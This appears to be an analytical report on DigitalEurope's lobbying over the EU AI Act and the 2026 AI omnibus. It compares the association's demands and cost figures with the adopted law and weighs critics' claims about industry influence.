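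Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 6 May that moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices where they were. In DigitalEurope's May statement, *AI omnibus* (2026), Bonefeld-Dahl summed up the deal as "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0", but said the negotiators had "dropped the ball" on medical technology. Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. The Council followed on 29 June, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the old deadline.

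### Demands and results

Counted from the Act's entry into force, the new dates compare with the old ones, and with the 48 months DigitalEurope had asked for in 2023, as follows:

| | Original date | New date | Months from August 2024 | Compared with 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 24, now 40 | 8 months short |
| AI in Annex I products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 36, now 48 | Equal |

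Manufacturers thus got the full period that negotiators had refused them in 2023. The date for Annex III also matches DigitalEurope's June 2025 formula, if the last standards arrive in December 2026. By February, however, DigitalEurope expected some standards to arrive only in 2027.

The other results are more mixed. The table compares DigitalEurope's demands with the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The entry on sandboxes comes from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

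| Demand | Adopted text | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Firm dates for high-risk duties | Firm dates, with no power to bring them forward | Yes |
| A separate law for the delay | One law for everything | No |
| All Annex I products in Section B | Machinery only, plus a way to reduce overlaps for other products | Partly |
| A legacy clause that covers GPAI models, and later units of an existing system | Nothing for GPAI models. Later units benefit, but only the preamble explains this | Partly |
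| No registration | Registration stays, with a shorter form for self-exempted systems | No |
| Data protection assessments instead of FRIAs | FRIAs stay, but deployers may reuse parts of the data protection assessment | Partly |
| No access to source code | Access stays, and the AI Office gains it for systems it supervises | No |
| An independent AI Office with wider powers | Wider powers without independence | Partly |
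| No common specifications | They stay | No |
| No compulsory template for monitoring products after sale | Guidance with a voluntary template | Yes |
| Looser rules on using sensitive data to correct bias | More companies may use such data, under the same strict conditions | Partly |
| Presumed compliance after a sandbox | No change | No |
| No CE marking, and no extra national measures against compliant systems | Both stay | No |

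The omnibus left DigitalEurope worse off on source code than before. It makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying GPAI model, and of AI in very large online platforms. The office has the same access rights for these systems as a national authority, and it can inspect premises and impose fines. DigitalEurope had asked for more supervision at EU level, but by a body outside the Commission.

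Two less visible changes in the omnibus helped manufacturers. The first comes close to confining the high-risk class to AI that directly affects a product's safety, which manufacturers had failed to achieve in 2023. It excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety, unless a failure would endanger people. For example, it normally excludes software that shortens the wait for a lift, but not software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger. The second excludes products that need an outside check only because of risks such as radio interference, which addresses part of DigitalEurope's complaint about radio equipment.

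The victory on machinery is limited because the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, and these must reflect those of the AI Act and offer a consistent level of protection. Manufacturers will deal with one law instead of two, but they will still have to manage risks, check their data and document their systems. For medical devices, toys, lifts and the other products left in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because the product law already offers equal protection. How much relief this brings will depend on how the Commission judges equivalence.

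Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, called the resulting changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Stan (2026) writes in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the EU's wider simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

### The cost figures

DigitalEurope supported these demands with a handful of figures, some of which it had used since 2022.

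| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About €300,000 | Commission data, according to press coverage of DigitalEurope's 2023 letter | A small company bringing one AI product to market |
| €319,000 | The Commission's 2021 impact assessment or the study behind it | Initial costs for a small company with a high-risk system |
| €600,000 | DigitalEurope, from a 2025 study for the German AI Association | The same, with more for certification and staff |
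| Almost 20% less AI investment | Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, 2021 | The whole European economy, under the first draft of the Act |

The first two figures are probably versions of one estimate. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* applied the €300,000 to any "AI-enabled product", but most AI products are not high-risk. The source of the €319,000 is unclear. The March letter attributes it to the Commission's impact assessment, while Bonefeld-Dahl, who rounds it to €320,000, attributes it to the supporting study. An analysis of both documents, *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, warns against confusing the two, because the Commission left out some costs that the study had included.

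The main omission was the quality management system, the documented procedures by which a company designs, tests and corrects its products. Setting one up can cost hundreds of thousands of euros. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff considered it "misleading" to count this cost, since most companies making AI systems already had such a system. A new start-up may not have one. But the companies to which Bonefeld-Dahl applied the figure included medical device makers, which already work under some of the strictest product rules in the world. The Act lets companies with an existing quality system add the AI requirements to it.

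Bonefeld-Dahl presents the €600,000 as an initial cost and adds up to €150,000 a year "on top of that", but the €600,000 already includes annual costs. Her footnote breaks it down into €300,000 for annual operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel, which is also an annual cost according to the March letter. The total may also count staff twice, since operating costs normally include them. In May DigitalEurope stated that moving machinery to Section B saves a typical small firm up to €600,000 in duplicated costs. However, the figure was an estimate of all compliance costs, and many of the duties will return through the Machinery Regulation.

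The fall in investment is the weakest figure. It comes from *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* by Mueller (2021), who also estimated a cost of €31 billion over five years. He based his figures on a study that CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, carried out for the Commission with two consultancies. After his figures made headlines, the CEPS researchers published a response stressing that informed debate depends on sound estimates of both costs and benefits.

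Mueller said that the debate depended on what share of AI systems would count as high-risk. For example, if compliance added 20 per cent to the cost of high-risk systems, and these made up a tenth of AI spending, total costs would rise by 2 per cent. His projection predates the Article 6(3) filter and the omnibus, but DigitalEurope was still citing it in May 2026. DigitalEurope's own estimate is much lower. Its article with "€31bn" in the headline puts the cost of the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, or €16.5 billion over five years.

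DigitalEurope also relied heavily on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. The March letter cites his estimate that the EU needs €750 billion to €800 billion more investment a year, alongside a compliance cost of around €500 billion. DigitalEurope, not Draghi, calculated the second figure, by scaling up an estimate from 2014. It covers the cost of complying with all EU regulation, and the AI Act accounts for less than 1 per cent of that cost by DigitalEurope's own figures.

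### After the omnibus

In its May statement, DigitalEurope promised to keep pressing for simplification and asked for industry to have a say in how the Commission reduces overlaps. Medical devices remain unresolved because the proposal to move them was part of the separate health package. The association had also presented its demand to end CE marking as preparation for the Commission's digital fitness check, a review of the combined effect of EU digital rules.

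DigitalEurope's agenda has since broadened. *Cut the red tape, unleash Europe's tech innovation* (2026), a joint statement with national associations, links deregulation with investment in defence and quantum computing. It was addressed to Ireland before the country took over the Council presidency in July. In October the association published the position paper *Towards a competitive and sovereign Europe*. On the AI Act, the Commission must next publish guidelines for manufacturers and settle the overlaps with product law by August 2027.

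## How much influence DigitalEurope had: critics, replies and evidence

Corporate Europe Observatory has published the most detailed reports on AI Act lobbying, several of them with the German group LobbyControl. The two groups argue that industry, especially the largest American technology companies, weakened the law. DigitalEurope gets little attention in most of this work, and two of the five main reports do not name it.

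### Meetings and money

For *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), the Observatory collected records of 35,287 lobby meetings that members of the European Parliament had declared by January 2023, and found that 1,012 concerned AI. Companies accounted for 39 per cent of these, trade associations for 17 per cent and civil society for 13 per cent. Google had the most meetings, 28, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18. DigitalEurope is not in the top ten, so it had at most nine. Its member Siemens had 12, more than Meta.

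The records are incomplete because most members of Parliament did not have to declare their meetings. Neither did their assistants, who often write the amendments, nor the national diplomats who negotiate in the Council. DigitalEurope may therefore have been more active than the ranking suggests.

Schyns also used documents from freedom of information requests and interviews with about a dozen insiders. She focuses on general-purpose AI and quotes DigitalEurope on it once, as wanting "the right responsibilities" to go to "the right actor" and companies to be free to settle this by contract. She treats this as part of a wider industry effort to shift duties from model developers to the companies that adapt the models. She calls DigitalEurope "Big Tech-funded", although the largest technology companies supply only a few per cent of its fee income.

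Corporate Europe Observatory concludes in the summary of its report *The lobbying ghost in the machine* that the lobbying "generated the desired results", because Parliament and the Council had both put off the question of general-purpose AI. But ten months later negotiators agreed on binding duties for every provider of such models.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), published during the trilogues, does not mention DigitalEurope, but it repeats the count of meetings for that year. Industry and trade associations had 185 of the 277 AI meetings that members of Parliament declared, or two thirds, up from 56 per cent in 2019–2022. They also had 84 of the 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI, while civil society had 12. Papers released by the Swedish government show that Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set its wording beside the three institutions'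 versions.

DigitalEurope is also absent from *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation with LobbyControl into the GPAI Code of Practice. Euronews (2025) reported that thirteen experts drafted the code and some 1,000 participants could comment. From interviews and lobby papers, the two groups found that model developers also had separate workshops with the experts in charge. Those reportedly invited included Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all DigitalEurope members. On the rules that concerned them most, these companies had better access than a trade association could have given them.

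DigitalEurope is more prominent in the spending figures. In October 2025 the two groups calculated that the digital industry declares €151 million a year in the EU Transparency Register, up from €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025). The ten biggest spenders, including DigitalEurope, together declare €49 million (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025). DigitalEurope's budget had grown by about €1.2 million in two years. It also has 27 passes to enter the EU institutions, compared with 16 for Google and 11 for Microsoft (Marinescu, *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*, 2025).

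Much of the increase in spending came from new registrants. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of digital companies and associations in the register rose from 565 to 733, while their average spending rose only from about €200,000 to €206,000. The same study counted 146 meetings between the Commission and Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Apple or Meta in the first half of 2025, and AI came up in 58 of them. That count does not measure DigitalEurope's access.

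The Commission also invited industry to help prepare the simplification package. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 participants in five workshops, which the Commission called "reality checks". Officials who hear mostly from companies will probably know more about compliance costs than about the people the rules protect. But companies also ask for more meetings when they expect to lose, so a high number of meetings can indicate weak influence as well as strong influence.

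### The omnibus compared with lobby papers

DigitalEurope features most in Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (January 2026). The two groups compared eight changes that the Commission had proposed to EU digital law with passages from industry papers. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), they found that seven of the changes closely matched the positions of large technology companies and their associations. The two groups themselves thought that insurers had been decisive for the eighth, on automated decisions.

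They quote DigitalEurope on four of the eight changes. Two of these concern data protection law. DigitalEurope wanted data without names to fall outside the law when the recipient cannot reasonably identify anyone, and firmer legal grounds for companies to use personal data to develop AI models. The other two concern the AI Act. The table shows how well all three proposed AI Act changes fit DigitalEurope's demands, and what became of each change.

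| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Whom the study quotes | Fit with DigitalEurope's demand | Law adopted in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registration for systems that providers have exempted themselves | DigitalEurope, Dot Europe | Loose. It wanted to abolish registration for all systems | Registration stays, with a shorter form |
| Later start for high-risk duties, linked to the standards | CCIA, DigitalEurope, Meta | Close, but it wanted 12 months after each standard and no final date | Later start, with fixed dates |
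| Wider use of sensitive data to correct bias | Google, the Information Technology Industry Council | Similar, though the study does not quote it | Wider use, under the same strict conditions |

The Commission's proposal on registration matches the demands of Dot Europe, an association of internet companies, more closely than those of DigitalEurope. Dot Europe asked for exactly what the Commission proposed, an exemption for systems that providers had judged harmless. The comparison understates DigitalEurope's role on sensitive data, because DigitalEurope had made a similar demand.

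DigitalEurope replied in February that the Observatory's publications "selectively attribute positions" to it by focusing on certain companies. It did not dispute any quotation, and the two quotations about the AI Act match its June 2025 paper. It defended its data protection proposals, saying they clarified existing concepts and would leave the core safeguards in place. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond, according to *EU*, the Business and Human Rights Centre's page of replies.

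The complaint about selection is partly fair, because the study covers neither machinery nor medical devices, and so leaves out DigitalEurope's most important proposal for manufacturers, the move to Section B. The omission has an innocent explanation, since the study examines what the Commission had put into the digital package, which included neither the machinery change nor the medical device change. But the manufacturers' demands do not cancel DigitalEurope's other demands, such as abolishing a public register.

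### From a match to influence

A lobbyist has influence only if their lobbying changes the result. Suppose a government wants to delay the AI Act because the standards are late and it has not yet appointed a regulator. It would vote for a delay even if DigitalEurope had not asked for one, so DigitalEurope's paper would have had no effect on the vote, even though the vote matched what the paper asked for.

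The January study's method makes such matches easy to find. It starts with changes the Commission made and looks for organisations that wanted them. Hundreds of organisations sent in papers, so there was usually at least one. The method does not count requests that the Commission ignored. The omnibus fully met two of DigitalEurope's 13 demands, partly met five and rejected six, according to the comparison in the previous section. That count is crude because it gives a voluntary template the same weight as a delay of more than a year.

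DigitalEurope's letter of November 2023 against strict rules for foundation models came after France, Germany and Italy had taken the same position and Parliament's negotiators had walked out. The letter may have encouraged the three governments to hold firm, but it can't have persuaded them to take that position. Like Bareis, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) pointed to Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which it said had captured the process "together with Big Tech". Mistral had an unusually direct connection to French politics, because Cédric O, a former digital minister, was one of its founding advisers and campaigned publicly against the rules.

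Shared wording is better evidence, especially when it is unusual. Google and Microsoft used identical language to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" become an optional risk in the GPAI Code of Practice, and the drafters moved it to the optional list in the third draft. Two competitors are unlikely to have chosen the same words by chance, and the request was narrow enough that the drafters may well have been responding to it. Still, the wording is stronger evidence of coordination between the companies than of their effect on the drafters.

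Meta told governments that the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". DigitalEurope and six other associations raised the same objection, but the negotiators included copyright duties anyway.

Other organisations shared most of DigitalEurope's main demands, which makes its influence much harder to trace. In the 2023 trilogues, for example, both DigitalEurope and Microsoft wanted providers to classify their own systems and show their reasoning only on request. The Commission then suggested a filter based on self-assessment, and the negotiators agreed to it in principle in late October, although Parliament's lawyers had warned that it gave producers too much discretion. DigitalEurope, Microsoft and the many other companies that had complained about the high-risk list could all have contributed to that result.

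Officials could settle some of these questions by explaining what changed their minds. The meeting minutes that the Observatory obtained record what a company requested but seldom why an official agreed. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told the Observatory that Microsoft staff had pressed her for voluntary commitments instead of binding ones. Her account is good evidence of what Microsoft wanted, but showing influence would require a similar account from a negotiator who agreed to such a request.

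### Machinery

The timing is consistent with DigitalEurope's claim of victory on machinery. The Commission left the transfer to Section B out of its November proposal, and Parliament and the Council added it while DigitalEurope was campaigning. If lobbying led to the change, it had more influence on members of Parliament and national governments than on the Commission.

But others were pushing in the same direction. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, pressed for lighter rules for industrial AI, and engineering associations, whose members build the machines, also wanted relief. Siemens belongs to DigitalEurope but also lobbies for itself, as its 12 meetings in the 2023 count show. The August deadline gave Parliament's negotiators a further reason to compromise.

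Comparing texts is of little help here, because moving a law from one list to another takes a line or two, and everyone who wants the move will ask for it in much the same words. The results are more informative. DigitalEurope wanted the transfer for every product in Annex I, and a general campaign does not explain why machinery moved while toys and lifts stayed. Pressure from Germany explains it better, since mechanical engineering is one of the country's largest industries and its government has a vote in the Council. The explanation isn't perfect, because Germany also has a large medical device industry.

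DigitalEurope probably made some difference. Its June 2025 paper gave sympathetic governments a detailed case, and its March letter showed that support extended well beyond engineering. But a chancellor can instruct his country's negotiators, whom DigitalEurope can only try to persuade. The evidence does not justify giving DigitalEurope the main credit.

### Medical devices

In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, but five months later the negotiators on the AI omnibus left them where they were. A comparison of lobby papers with Commission proposals would have counted the proposal as a success for DigitalEurope.

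The case shows why a Commission proposal is a poor measure of influence over a law. DigitalEurope did not get the change even though the Commission supported it, because Parliament and the Council were harder to convince.

It is less clear how much the defeat reveals about DigitalEurope's strength. The negotiators may have thought the idea unsafe, or they may have left it to the health package, where it is still under consideration. If that package moves medical devices to Section B, the defeat will have done little more than delay the change DigitalEurope wanted. Even then, DigitalEurope would not necessarily be responsible, because the shortage of notified bodies gave the Commission its own reason to reduce their workload.

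### Different aims, and a consumer objection

Industry associations wanted different things from the omnibus, although critics often speak of the industry as one actor. CCIA Europe, which represents companies such as Google and Amazon, responded to the November proposal by calling for a "more ambitious, all-encompassing review", according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*. DigitalEurope also wanted further changes, but it wanted the EU to pass the delay first.

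The two associations also wanted to delay different things. In the passages that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote, DigitalEurope limits its request to high-risk requirements, whereas CCIA asks to delay "AI Act implementation" until 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes of practice or standards. Codes of practice matter mainly to developers of general-purpose models, so CCIA's version could have postponed their duties as well. That would have helped Google a great deal but made little difference to a company that makes packaging machines. The omnibus delayed the high-risk duties but not those for general-purpose models, which is closer to DigitalEurope's request. But governments worried that standards weren't ready would have made the same choice.

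BEUC objected that the simplification plans would mainly benefit large companies at the expense of consumers. For the AI Act this is only partly right, since small companies wanted a delay too. But BEUC has a point about the effect on consumers. The rules for credit scoring, for example, will now start 16 months later than planned. If a biased system refuses someone a loan in early 2027, that person will have to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, and will have no right under the AI Act to an explanation of the system's part in the decision.
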